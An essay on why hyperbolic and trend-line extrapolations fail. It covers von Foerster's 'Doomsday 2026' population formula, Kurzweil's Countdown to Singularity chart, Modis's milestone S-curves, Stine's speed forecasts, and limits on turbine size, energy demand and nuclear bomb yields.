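The data typically differed from the curve by about 7%. Since 0.87 of a year ends in mid-November, the fit was consistent with the date in the paper's title, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Yakovenko (2025) explains in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

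The paper also claimed that, with the evidence of their times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 the margin was about 10 years. Each margin is between about an eighth and a quarter of the time then left, so the margins shrank largely because the date was getting closer.

The choice of threshold makes little difference to the predicted date on such a curve. The formula gives a population of 100 billion at 1.8 years before t₀. With the paper's figure for land area, each person has more than a square metre of land until about 11 hours before t₀.

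### How seriously they meant it

Time magazine reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not believe humanity would breed itself to infinity in 66 years. He was using the equation to get attention for a point about accelerating growth. The paper is full of jokes. It says the pessimists of the day are wrong to expect famine, because our great-great-grandchildren "will be squeezed to death" before they can starve. It also runs the formula backwards to find the date of the first human and gets 200 billion years ago, more than eight times the age it quotes for the universe.

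But von Foerster and colleagues were serious in proposing a "peoplo-stat", some arrangement of taxes or laws that would hold the population constant at any agreed level. In 1960 that would have meant cutting the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. They expected trouble on the date they gave if growth went on as before, and they hoped that people would stop the growth.

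### How the population left the curve

The table compares the population given by the formula with the actual mid-year population, both in billions. The last column shows the growth rate the formula implies at that time, which is k divided by the time left until the formula reaches infinity.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% a year |
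| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 16% |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.2 to 8.3 | 268% |

The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives the lower of the two figures for 2026, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) quotes the higher one, which is a United Nations projection.

The formula predicted population well for a third of a century, and if anything its figures were too low. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) says it was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall behind it around 1993, halfway to the predicted date. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?*, which adds later data to the original plot, puts the visible break from the formula at about 2000.

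Anyone watching the population growth rate would have known sooner that the formula was failing. The formula predicted that the rate would pass 2% in 1977 and keep rising. The actual rate peaked at slightly over 2% in the 1960s and then declined, and Statistics Times gives 0.83% for 2026. By about 1980 the rate was clearly falling, but the total population still seemed to fit the formula because it included decades of past growth.

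Even without data, it was possible to set a date by which the formula had to fail. If a quarter of the population are women of childbearing age, each of them has a baby every year, and nobody dies, the population grows by 25% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from the end of 2022 onwards, so it had to fail by then, however many children people chose to have. In practice, growth would have fallen short of the formula much earlier.

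The link between prosperity and births changed. The equation combines two steps, in which more people bring better living conditions and better living conditions make the population grow faster. The second step held while prosperity mainly meant that fewer children died, but it reversed as richer families chose to have fewer children. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) attributes the slowdown in population growth mainly to rising living standards, which offer people things they would rather do than raise more children. He points out that China, with about a fifth of the world's people, was the only country to impose nationwide birth control by law.

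IBTimes UK reports that the global birth rate is now slightly under half its 1960 level. This is very nearly the cut von Foerster and colleagues asked for, and it happened without a peoplo-stat. The population is still growing because death rates also fell and many countries have a large generation of young adults.

The original assumption had some basis, though. Bradshaw et al. (2026) divide the population record into a "facilitation" phase and a later negative phase, in which growth slows as numbers rise. Flinders University's press release about the work, *Global human population pushing Earth past breaking point* (2026), describes global growth speeding up before the 1950s. So von Foerster and colleagues described a real feedback, but they published just as it was ending.

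### Why a log-log plot fixes the date badly

The ±5.50 years only covers scatter around a curve whose shape the authors had already chosen. Changing the exponent moves the date by much more. *End of the world in 2026?* reports a reasonably good fit with t₀ = 2100 and k = 1.17.

The same data can fit a line that reaches infinity in 2027 or one that does so in 2100, because nearly all the data lie far from either date. In the year 1, about 2,026 years remained until 2027 and 2,099 until 2100, a difference of under 4%, which is too small to see on a logarithmic axis. The difference had grown to about a third by 1800, and the time left until 2100 became twice the time left until 2027 only in the middle of the twentieth century. The estimated date therefore depends on the last few points, even though two thousand years of history determine the line's slope.

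The forecaster also has to choose t₀ before drawing the plot, since the bottom axis shows the time left until t₀. Yakovenko describes an analysis in which Johansen and Sornette tried three values of t₀ on data up to 2000. They got an exponent of 0.88 with 2030, 1.01 with 2040 and 1.14 with 2050, all close to the simple hyperbola's exponent of 1.

Yakovenko prefers to plot 1/N against ordinary time. For a hyperbola, 1/N = (t₀ − t)/C, a straight line that falls to zero at t₀, so one can read the date off the plot without guessing it in advance. Physicists use such reciprocal plots for phase transitions and for reactors approaching a chain reaction.

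On this plot, population from 1700 to 2000 follows a line that reaches zero in 2030. That date is close to the 1960 result, but the line fits only after 1700. From 10,000 BC to about 3000 BC, Yakovenko finds roughly exponential growth, with the population multiplying by 2.7 every 2,800 years. Growth then accelerated gently along a curve that reaches infinity in 3130. In about 1693 the population switched to the faster curve, a change he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels.

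If he is right, the story about Elizabeth I is wrong, because a forecaster in 1600 with perfect data and the right method would have extended the slow curve and put the date of infinity about 1,100 years too late. The 1960 paper's single line through two millennia obscured the change because the plot had few early points and a logarithmic axis.

### A peak in place of the infinity

After 2000 the values of 1/N rise above the straight line. Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola with

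N = C/√((t₀ − t)² + τ²)

where τ is a cut-off time. Far from t₀ the cut-off makes almost no difference and the curve is the old hyperbola. Near t₀ it stops the population from becoming infinite, and turns the infinity into a peak of height C/τ. His fit to World Bank data gives τ = 32 years and a maximum of 8.23 billion people in 2030, followed by a fall to 5.82 billion by 2062.

The fit follows the data from 1700 to 2023 closely, but the peak in 2030 comes largely from the choice of formula. The formula is symmetrical around t₀, so the population has to start falling on the date when the hyperbola would have become infinite. The physicist Sergei Kapitza chose a formula in which growth is fastest at t₀ and the population levels off afterwards. Yakovenko rejects that version because growth peaked long before 2030. He also says that later dates such as 2040 and 2050 fit the data up to 2000 well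 enough, and he rules them out only because his square-root curve then cannot fit the data after 2000.

The predicted peak of 8.23 billion already looks too low. The last figure in his data is 8.06 billion for 2023, and at 0.83% growth a year the population would have passed 8.23 billion around the start of 2026. The World Bank's numbers are slightly lower than the UN's, but not by enough to change this much. For the prediction to hold, growth would also have to fall to zero within four years.

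Demographers, who work from births, deaths and ages in each country, expect world population to peak much later. The United Nations (2024) projects a peak of about 10.3 billion people in the mid-2080s. Bradshaw et al. fit a simple model of slowing growth to the negative phase and get a higher, earlier peak.

| Forecast | Peak year | Peak population |
|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko | 2030 | 8.23 billion |
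| Bradshaw et al. | 2067 to 2076 | 11.7 to 12.4 billion |
| United Nations | mid-2080s | 10.3 billion |
| US Census Bureau | 2092 | 10.6 billion |

Yakovenko allows that the peak could come a decade or two later than 2030, and says that this delay would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is fair if the question is whether hyperbolic growth has ended, which it has, but a decade or two is a large error for anyone who wants to know the date of the peak.

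### The same curve in economics

Economists have modeled von Foerster's feedback more explicitly. In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), Michael Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves faster when there are more people. He also assumed that the population is always as large as its technology can feed. Together, these assumptions make the population's growth rate proportional to its size, which is the 1960 equation with k = 1.

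Kremer checked this against population estimates going back a million years, and found that growth rates had risen with population until the recent slowdown. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from each other around 10,000 BC. By 1500 the largest of them, the Old World, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This order matches the theory and doesn't depend on a fitted curve, although four or five regions are a very small sample.

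David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) models gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It fits an equation of the same family to estimates from 10,000 BC to 2019 and adds random shocks, so its forecast is a range of possible paths. The median path becomes infinite in 2047.

Because a finite planet cannot produce infinite output, Roodman took the result as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable rather than as a literal forecast. The instability could lead to another economic explosion, most plausibly through artificial intelligence, or to a collapse, which his model can also produce once it includes depletable natural resources. He also noted that growth in recent decades had been slower than the model predicted. This matters because recent decades have by far the best data, and because Kremer's link from wealth to population no longer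 holds in that period.

The older data may not support any date. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel objected that figures for population and output before modern times are mostly guesswork. They cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly along a hyperbola, or stayed roughly exponential for long periods and jumped to a faster rate a few times, for instance with farming and with industry. Only a smooth hyperbola reaches infinity at a particular date. If growth came in jumps, a forecaster has to guess when the next one will come and how large it will be.

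Yakovenko's switch in 1693 fits Garfinkel's account better than it fits a single smooth curve. But it does not independently confirm that account, because it relies on early population figures that are reconstructions of the kind Garfinkel distrusts.

### The Countdown to Singularity

Von Foerster and colleagues estimated their end date from data. The end date in Kurzweil's chart "Countdown to Singularity", from his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), is instead the date on which someone draws the chart. It shows milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The vertical axis gives the years from each milestone to the next, and the horizontal axis gives the years before the present, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

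An invented example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose equally important events occur at a steady rate forever. A historian has room for eight of them and, like most people, knows recent history best, so she picks events from 10, 20, 40 and 80 years ago, and so on back to 1,280. A predecessor working in 1500 picked events the same numbers of years before 1500.

| Years before the chart | Date, chart of 2000 | Date, chart of 1500 | Years to the next event |
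|---|---|---|---|
| 1,280 | 720 | 220 | 640 |
| 640 | 1360 | 860 | 320 |
| 320 | 1680 | 1180 | 160 |
| 160 | 1840 | 1340 | 80 |
| 80 | 1920 | 1420 | 40 |
| 40 | 1960 | 1460 | 20 |
| 20 | 1980 | 1480 | 10 |
| 10 | 1990 | 1490 | |

Each gap is half the age of the event, so both historians get a perfectly straight line on log-log axes. If the first extends her line, it shows events a week apart two weeks before she draws the chart, and infinitely frequent on the day she draws it. Her predecessor gets the same result for 1500, even though nothing in their world is speeding up.

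Real lists of milestones look much like this one. Modis, a physicist who collected the data behind a related graph in Kurzweil's book, published 28 milestones from the big bang to the Internet, with ages counted back from 2000. In 26 of the 27 gaps, the time to the next milestone is between 35% and 75% of the milestone's age. The median is 51%. In the last gap, it is 90%.

### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil

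Kevin Drum noticed that Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, he extended it to the month before he wrote, and found that "paradigm-busting" inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Drum agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, but wanted to know why the chart implied that the Singularity was imminent when the book predicted it for 2045.

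Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. Modis's dates support this. If we remove the milestones after 1800 and count the ages of the rest back from that year, the last five gaps range from 45% to 93% of the milestone's age. On a chart covering more than seven factors of ten, the milestones still form a nearly straight line that points to a singularity in 1800.

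Kelly conflated this argument with a separate one about exponentials, which he mistakenly described as straight on log-log axes (they are straight on semi-log axes). On ordinary axes, an exponential seems to take off near the end of whatever period the chart covers, as coal consumption seemed to in the 1890s. The takeoff again always appears to be happening in the present, but this is because of the scale of the vertical axis, not the choice of events, and the growth is real.

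In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension of the line "utterly invalid". He held that a forecaster may extend a straight line only when time is on a linear axis and the quantity is on a logarithmic one, and even then must check that the technology will not hit a limit. He used the log-log chart only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

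Kurzweil denied that his singularity was an infinity and compared it instead to a black hole's event horizon, beyond which it is hard to see. He argued that smooth growth can still change the world when it reaches a certain size, and gave the early Internet as an example. When the Arpanet grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000 and then 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the network later grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, the curve had the same shape, but the consequences were enormous. Under this defence, a forecaster must still choose the size at which growth becomes dangerous, a choice that the infinite date had seemed to make unnecessary. Kurzweil based his own date on a separate forecast of computer hardware.

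He was right to reject the extension, but his rule about axes is too broad. The 1960 population curve was a straight line on log-log axes against time, and extending it gave good forecasts for about thirty years. The Countdown chart is misleading because its zero was set at the present day instead of being estimated from the milestones.

The chart cannot establish a later date either. Suppose the gaps were shrinking to zero in 2045, and each was half the time left until then. The gap after an event 1,000 years before 2000 would be 522 years, compared with 500 if the gaps reached zero in 2000, and the two lines would overlap on the plot. The gap after an event 50 years before 2000 would be 47.5 years instead of 25. The choice between "now" and 2045 therefore depends on one or two recent events and on someone's opinion of which ones count.

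Kurzweil still used the chart, more modestly, as evidence of past acceleration. Even that use is in doubt, because the invented historians got their line without any acceleration. Technology surely has changed faster in the past two centuries than in the Stone Age, but the evidence for that comes from measurable quantities such as output, population and energy use.

### Modis's milestones and his S-curve

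Modis is unusually frank about his data, which came from 15 timelines of great events, 12 of them independent. One had no dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One came from an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar" covered the whole span with dates. The timelines contained 302 events in total, and Modis used the clusters among them as his 28 milestones. Specialists in particular periods had compiled many of the lists, so some periods were covered more heavily than others.

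In an afterthought, Modis asks whether events only seem to crowd together near the present. Someone had told him that he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Edison, or people a thousand years from now, would agree. Recent events are easier to remember, and he thinks this alone could explain the pattern.

He argues that the acceleration, if real, should follow an S-curve. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the change each brings is inversely proportional to the time until the next. He then plots change against milestone number, from 1 to 28, and fits two curves, an exponential and the growth rate of an S-curve, which rises to a peak and then falls.

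| Milestone | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

An exponential on this plot reaches infinity at a finite date, unlike an exponential in time. Each milestone brings roughly 2.1 times as much change as the last, so each gap is a little under half the one before, and the gaps add up to a finite number of years. Adams's phases would have done the same if he had made each one half as long as the last. In the fit, milestones are six days apart by 2022, and change becomes infinite less than a year later.

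The exponential version has plainly failed. Nobody could list a new event on the scale of agriculture or the steam engine for every week of 2022, although some people would count large language models as the 29th milestone.

That does not make the S-curve right, and Modis says it fits the data only slightly better than the exponential, which he calls a weak argument for it. He relies more on the forecasts, since in 2012 he could see no candidate for the milestone that the exponential predicted for 2009. The S-curve puts the fastest change in the mid-1990s, which would mean that people born in the 1940s see more change than anyone before or after them. Since an S-curve is symmetrical, he also concludes that the universe has about 15 billion years left, which is a reason to doubt the method.

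His other S-curves depend heavily on which years he includes. His curve for world population from 1900 to 2009 flattens during this century, but his curve for population since the time of Christ rises to a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. In 2005 he also forecast that Internet use outside the United States and the European Union would climb from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, then pause before a new S-curve began. Well over half of the people outside those two regions are now online.

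The S-curve puts the next milestone in 2033. Nobody can check Modis's prediction the way they could check one about population or Internet users, because historians decide which events were milestones, and their choices will depend on their own perspective.

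## Power, speed and bomb size: trend lines that met engineering limits

Vehicle speed is a better test of trend lines than historical milestones, because anyone can look up the records and no historian has to choose them. In 1961 G. Harry Stine forecast that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He had been a rocket engineer at White Sands, the American missile range, and understood the machines on his chart well, but he trusted the curve more. At the time of the forecast, he was using trend curves to pick research projects for a company in New York.

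### Stine's curves

Stine, in *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, plotted the fastest speed people had reached against the date. A runner managed 10 miles per hour, a horse 30, a sailing ship 40 by 1800 and a train 128 in 1905. Aeroplanes started at 30 in 1903 and passed twice the speed of sound in the early 1950s, followed by rockets. The curve bent upward on semi-log axes, so he switched to a reversed logarithmic time axis, where it still bent upward. He concluded that things were happening even faster than people believed. The bend may only have meant that his time axis ended too late, since a hyperbola bends upward on such a plot whenever the chosen end date is later than the date at which the hyperbola goes to infinity.

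He wrote that all trend curves were rising in the same way and would go vertical before 2000. He predicted that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the whole Sun produces, and that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents.

The Sun puts out about 30 trillion times as much power as the world used in 2000. The Earth intercepts roughly one part in two billion of that output, so one person using a Sun's worth of power on Earth would heat the planet about two billion times as strongly as sunlight does. Stine pointed out that an energy source needs an energy sink, somewhere for the energy to go, and asked what people would do with so much of it. But he treated this as a question for science fiction writers and did not revise the date.

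The lifespan curve had the same kind of limit as Adams's coal curve. American life expectancy rose by about 22 years between 1900 and 1960, largely because far fewer infants and children died. Child mortality cannot fall below zero, and by 1960 most of the possible decline had already happened. Life expectancy rose by about seven years over the next forty years.

Stine had good reason to trust his curves, though. He reports that Air Force researchers drew the speed curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape speed soon after. Sputnik went into orbit in October 1957, and a Soviet probe escaped the Earth's gravity in January 1959. Expert forecasts were much less accurate. According to the editor's introduction to Stine's essay, *Look* magazine combined scientists' views at the start of 1958 and predicted the first crewed satellite between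 1970 and 1980. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, the year Stine gave.

The Air Force forecast had engineering behind it as well as a curve. German V-2 rockets had flown during the war, and reaching orbit took bigger rockets with more stages, but no new physics. (The officers also drew the curve to get the Air Force moving, and the Air Force was one of the bodies that could make it come true.) Going much faster than orbital speed is another matter. A rocket's final speed is

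v = u · ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass at launch and m₁ is the mass left when the fuel runs out. Kerosene engines have an exhaust speed of about 3 kilometres per second, and reaching orbit takes about 9.4, including losses to gravity and air. Each tonne that arrives therefore needs about 23 tonnes at launch. Twice the speed needs 527 tonnes, and ten times the speed needs about 40 trillion.

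Rocket engineers had known this equation for decades, so Stine's curve required a new kind of engine. Stine admitted he had "no idea" how anyone would reach near-infinite speed, and concluded that a major scientific breakthrough must come within twenty years. Forecasters normally extend a trend because they expect its causes to continue, but Stine used the curve to infer a cause that nobody had found.

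Near the speed of light, even a perfect engine would run short of energy. In *STINE*, an extract from his book *The Spike*, the science fiction writer Damien Broderick (1997) says that a 100-ton ship at 99.99% of the speed of light would carry more than 220 million megatons of energy. The standard formula gives about 150 million, or around 1,600 years of world energy use at the rate for the year 2000. He calls the trends "idle curves linking four or five quite disparate historical trajectories". When Broderick (1996) asked Stine about the forecasts, Stine stood by them and replied that science fiction was still too conservative.

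The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 miles per hour returning from the Moon in 1969, and no crew since has gone appreciably faster. In an exchange quoted by Sullivan (1997), Hal Finney remarked that anyone extrapolating the trend in human speed records from about 1970 would have expected people to reach Jupiter by 2000.

### Propellers, jets and heat

Aircraft records show how each of Stine's vehicles levelled off.

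| Type of aircraft | Early record | At the end of the fast rise | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piston engine and propeller | 127 mph, 1913 | 469 mph, 1939 | 532 mph, 2017 |
| Jet | 606 mph, 1945 | 2,193 mph, 1976 | no improvement |
| Rocket plane | 891 mph, 1947 | 4,519 mph, 1967 | no improvement |

A propeller's tips reach the speed of sound before the aircraft does, because they rotate as well as move forward with the plane. The two speeds combine by Pythagoras's theorem. The tips of a 10-foot propeller turning 1,400 times a minute rotate at 500 miles per hour. If the plane flies at 575, the tips move at about 760, the speed of sound at sea level. Shock waves then form on the blades, and drag wastes much of the engine's power. Turning the propeller more slowly lets the plane fly a little faster before this happens, but piston-engined planes have gained only 13% in speed since 1939.

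A jet engine has no propeller, but at high speed the air still heats the aircraft. Where the air comes to a stop against the nose and the front edges of the wings, its energy of motion turns into heat, and the rise in temperature grows roughly with the square of the speed. High in the atmosphere, where the surrounding air is at −56°C, the stopped air reaches about 117°C at twice the speed of sound. Aluminium can withstand that, and Concorde's designers chose their cruising speed with this in mind. At the 1976 record speed the temperature is about 410°C, and Lockheed built the record-holder, the SR-71 spy plane, mostly of titanium. At twice the record speed it would be about 1,600°C, close to titanium's melting point.

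*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses airspeed as an example of a trend that did flatten. It suggests that a smart engineer could have worked out that ramjets, which use the plane's own speed to compress the air, reach their limit at about 3,500 kilometres per hour (2,200 miles per hour). But the SR-71 had turbojets, and an uncrewed ramjet test vehicle had already passed four times the speed of sound in the 1950s. The X-15 rocket plane flew twice as fast as the SR-71 in 1967, although the heat burned holes in its lower tail fin. So people stopped at 3,500 kilometres per hour even though engineers knew of ways to go faster.

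They stopped because the next step was expensive and few customers wanted it. Satellites could photograph other countries without risking a pilot. Airlines found that flying at even twice the speed of sound used too much fuel and made too much noise for most routes. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* also gives this reason, which explains the plateau better than the supposed limit on ramjets does. If the jet record had kept growing at its average rate from 1945 to 1976, it would now be about 18,000 miles per hour, slightly more than orbital speed.

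Broderick cites a similar forecast from 1973, when the futurist FM-2030 expected hypersonic planes by the late 1980s that would take passengers anywhere on the planet in under forty minutes. Broderick calls these planes feasible but impossibly expensive, which is too generous. A satellite in a low orbit needs about 44 minutes to get halfway round the world. A plane that did it in forty would fly faster than orbital speed, and its engines would have to push it down to keep it from climbing away.

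### Envelope curves

Forecasters call Stine's long trend an envelope curve, a term Stine did not use. MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves* defines it as the line that connects the tangents of successive S-curves, where each S-curve is one generation of a technology that does the same job. Kurzweil's defence of exponential growth also relies on this idea.

The idea is sound as a description of the past. It is also the best answer to someone who assumes that a whole trend is over because one technology is levelling off. The first jet aircraft flew in Germany four months after a Messerschmitt set the piston speed record in April 1939. A forecaster who knew only about propellers when that record was set would have expected speeds to stall below 600 miles per hour.

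Extending an envelope, however, requires forecasting inventions. Suppose each new technology reaches four times the limit of the one before, roughly the ratio between the jet and piston records. The envelope then doubles every 15 years if successors come 30 years apart, but every 30 years if the next one takes 60. The rate depends on when the successor arrives and how much better it is, and neither can be determined from measurements of the current technology.

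An envelope also has much less data behind it than it seems to. Pilots set dozens of official speed records between 1906 and 1976, but those records span only one change of technology, from propellers to jets. Stine's chart went back to 30,000 BC and included perhaps half a dozen.

Broderick's complaint about disparate trajectories adds another difficulty, because each generation of technology on a trend line has to do the same job as the one before. Jets replaced propeller planes on the same routes, with the same airports and paying passengers, but Moon rockets did not replace jets. Once Stine's curve passed from aircraft to rockets, its continued growth depended on government space budgets instead of commercial demand for faster travel.

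A forecaster can check whether a successor to the current technology already exists. Jet engines were running on test stands in Britain and Germany in 1939, but in 1961 nobody had a prototype, or even a theory, for an engine that could keep speeds rising along Stine's curve.

### Bigger turbines and more electricity

Power companies invested billions of dollars on the basis of two trend lines that seemed much safer than Stine's. Hirsh and Sovacool, in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change*, give the figures for the steam turbines that drive generators. A Chicago utility installed a 5-megawatt unit in 1905, a 12-megawatt unit in 1911 and a 208-megawatt unit in 1929. Other American utilities had units of 1,000 megawatts in 1965 and 1,300 in 1972. Capacity had doubled eight times in 67 years. American electricity use grew by 12% a year from 1900 to 1920 and by 7% from 1920 to 1973. At 7%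 it doubled about every ten years, the rate Adams had assumed for coal.

The two trends reinforced each other. If a pipe's circumference triples, its cross-section grows ninefold, so it carries about nine times as much steam for perhaps three times as much metal. A large turbine also needs hardly more staff than a small one. Larger units therefore made electricity cheaper, customers bought more of it, and utilities had a reason to order even larger units. In 2004 money, residential customers paid 544 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1892 and 10 cents in 1970. Because of this link, the two straight lines were not independent evidence, and if one broke, the other was likely to follow.

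Power-station efficiency was the first of these trends to end. Thomas Edison's station of 1882 turned 2.5% of its fuel's energy into electricity, and the best plants of the 1960s managed about 40%, which is four doublings. A fifth doubling, to about 80%, was impossible for steam plants like these. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature T₁ and gives it off at T₂ can convert at most 1 − T₂/T₁ of it into work, which is 64% for steam at 565°C and cooling water at 30°C. Real plants fall well below this limit because much of the heat goes into boiling water at lower temperatures.

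Hotter steam would raise the limit on a plant's efficiency, but it also weakens and corrodes steel, and alloys that can withstand it cost more. Hirsh and Sovacool report that the plants that reached 40% efficiency broke down so often that managers went back to ordering less efficient ones. The average plant stayed at about 33%.

Turbine size also ran into engineering limits. In units above 1,000 megawatts, turbine blades distorted and furnaces caused problems. Breakdowns can cancel the advantage of size. In a hypothetical example, five 200-megawatt units that each run 85% of the time deliver an average of 850 megawatts, while a single 1,000-megawatt unit that runs 70% of the time delivers 700. When the large unit fails, the utility also loses all of its output at once, so it must keep more spare capacity. Managers settled for smaller, proven machines. If the largest size had kept doubling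 at its average rate since 1905, it would have reached about 13,000 megawatts by 2000, but the largest turbines running today produce about 1,750.

All this had begun before the oil embargo of 1973. Improvements in efficiency and size had previously offset rising labour and material costs, but they no longer did, so when fuel and borrowing became expensive, utilities had to ask regulators for higher prices. Customers responded by buying less electricity. Use fell for a time, and growth from 1973 to 2003 averaged only about 2.4% a year. A utility that planned in 1973 for ten more years of 7% growth would have ended up with about 55% more capacity than it needed. According to Blackwell's synopsis of Hirsh's book on the industry, most managers did not recognise the technical problem or did not want to believe in it.

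National energy forecasters made the same mistake. In *What Can History Teach Us*, Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002) compared forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with actual use. The last official forecast before the 1973 oil embargo extended growth of 3.6% a year to reach 201 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). A 1975 revision lowered the forecast to 172 exajoules, but actual use was 103.

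Craig and colleagues also describe a forecast by Chauncey Starr, a prominent advocate of nuclear power. Starr noticed in the 1960s that the share of the country's energy used to make electricity had grown by 2.6% a year for decades, and he extended that trend as a straight line on semi-log paper. His line reached 50% in 2000, when the actual share was 33%, and would reach 100%, the maximum possible, in 2027. They note that Starr did not consider where this limit might take effect. They also describe a 1962 forecast by the Atomic Energy Commission, which assumed electricity demand would keep growing as it had, in order to sell nuclear plants. By the 1980s, orders for new plants had vanished.

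The embargo, which no one could have foreseen from trend lines or engineering, explains only part of this. A well-known economic forecast of 1979, made after the embargo, assumed prices for 2000 that turned out about right, but still overestimated energy use by more than 60% because it underestimated how much more efficiently people would learn to use energy. Engineers had been measuring the potential for such savings since the early 1970s, and had found that buildings and machines wasted far more energy than made economic sense.

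Some people foresaw the slowdown by looking at what energy was used for. In the 1970s the California Energy Commission noted that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so sales to new users could not keep driving demand. It correctly concluded that growth in electricity use was likely to slow. The physicist Amory Lovins built a national scenario from calculations of possible efficiency gains. His figure for total energy use in 2000 was very close to the actual one, although he expected use to be falling by then and it was rising. When researchers asked energy experts to grade the studies of the period, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave Lovins's an E for quality, the lowest mark.

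A forecast can also be right by luck. A 1963 study predicted American energy use in 1980 almost exactly, because growth exceeded its trend line in the 1960s and fell short of it in the 1970s. The same line predicted 141 exajoules for 2000, which was 37% too high.

### Bombs that grew and then shrank

The explosive power of the largest nuclear weapons rose faster than anything on Stine's chart. Wellerstein (2021) gives the sequence in *An unearthly spectacle*. The Hiroshima bomb of 1945 had a yield of 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. The United States tested a 10-megaton device in 1952 and a 15-megaton bomb in 1954, a thousandfold rise over Hiroshima in under nine years. On 30 October 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, later nicknamed Tsar Bomba, that was designed to be capable of 100 megatons. From 1945 to 1961, the record yield doubled about every 17 months.

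Physics allowed yields far above that level. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to compress and ignite a second stage, and designers can make the later stages larger. In July 1954 Edward Teller, one of the inventors of the design, told a secret committee that his laboratory was working on bombs of 1,000 and 10,000 megatons. The trend line would have reached 10,000 megatons in about 1972. The laboratory planned to test a prototype for the 1,000-megaton bomb in 1956 but never did.

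Instead the record has stood since 1961, and individual weapons have become smaller. In 2021 the largest bomb in the American arsenal had a yield of 1.2 megatons, a twelfth of the 1954 test. The reason lies partly in geometry. A blast spreads its energy through a volume, and the volume grows as the cube of the distance. The distance at which it does a given amount of damage therefore grows only as the cube root of the yield. The damaged area grows as the square of that distance:

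area ∝ Y^(2/3)

A 50-megaton bomb has 50 times the yield of a 1-megaton bomb, but it damages only about 13.6 times the area, because 50^(2/3) is 13.6. Fifty separate 1-megaton bombs would damage 50 times the area, or 3.7 times as much as the single large one. On a log-log plot of damaged area against yield, the slope is two-thirds, and someone who looks only at yield will overestimate how much destruction each step adds. (The rule itself fails for the largest bombs Teller had in mind. Wellerstein explains that they would in effect blow a hole in the atmosphere.)

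The cube root also means that a weapon landing half as far from its target needs only an eighth of the yield to do the same damage. As missile guidance improved, military planners could gain more from better aim than from larger explosions.

Weight was another drawback of large bombs. According to the National WWII Museum's *Tsar Bomba*, the 1961 bomb was 26 feet long and weighed almost 60,000 pounds, and the crew that dropped it were told they had a 50% chance of surviving. The Soviet Union's few long-range missiles at the time could not carry anything so heavy. Such bombs were also hard to build. Wellerstein describes an earlier giant bomb for which Soviet workers welded the front of the casing together from 1,520 pieces. Officials shelved that bomb because they could not predict its blast and fallout.

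This was less obvious at the time than it may seem now. American officials publicly dismissed the 50-megaton test as a stunt, but Wellerstein finds in declassified files that the Kennedy administration took the bomb seriously as a weapon and may have considered copying it. Politics also helped end the trend. Andrei Sakharov, who led the Soviet project, worried about deaths from fallout and hoped that setting an absolute record would make this the last series of atmospheric tests. Within two years the two countries had signed a treaty banning such tests, which made it much harder to develop larger bombs.

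A trend line for bomb size could have misled a forecaster about whether the danger was growing, which is a worse error than getting a date wrong. Someone who in 1955 had chosen 100 megatons as the danger threshold would have been reassured when the record stopped rising after 1961. But the world's stockpiles kept growing until the mid-1980s, when they held roughly 70,000 warheads, and missiles could deliver many of them in half an hour. By then the danger came from the number of warheads, their accuracy and the speed of delivery, none of which the chart included.

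### Limits that engineers declared too early

Engineers also make the opposite mistake, in which an expert has the facts but cannot accept where they lead. Arthur C. Clarke called this a "failure of nerve" in the early 1960s. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *EETD energy forecasting* gives the example of George Westinghouse, the inventor of the air brake, who wrote that trains were unlikely ever to go faster than 30 miles per hour. If he did write that, he was wrong, because some trains had already passed 60 miles per hour by the time he was born in 1846. Forecasters made a similar mistake about solar power. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard way of fitting S-curves.

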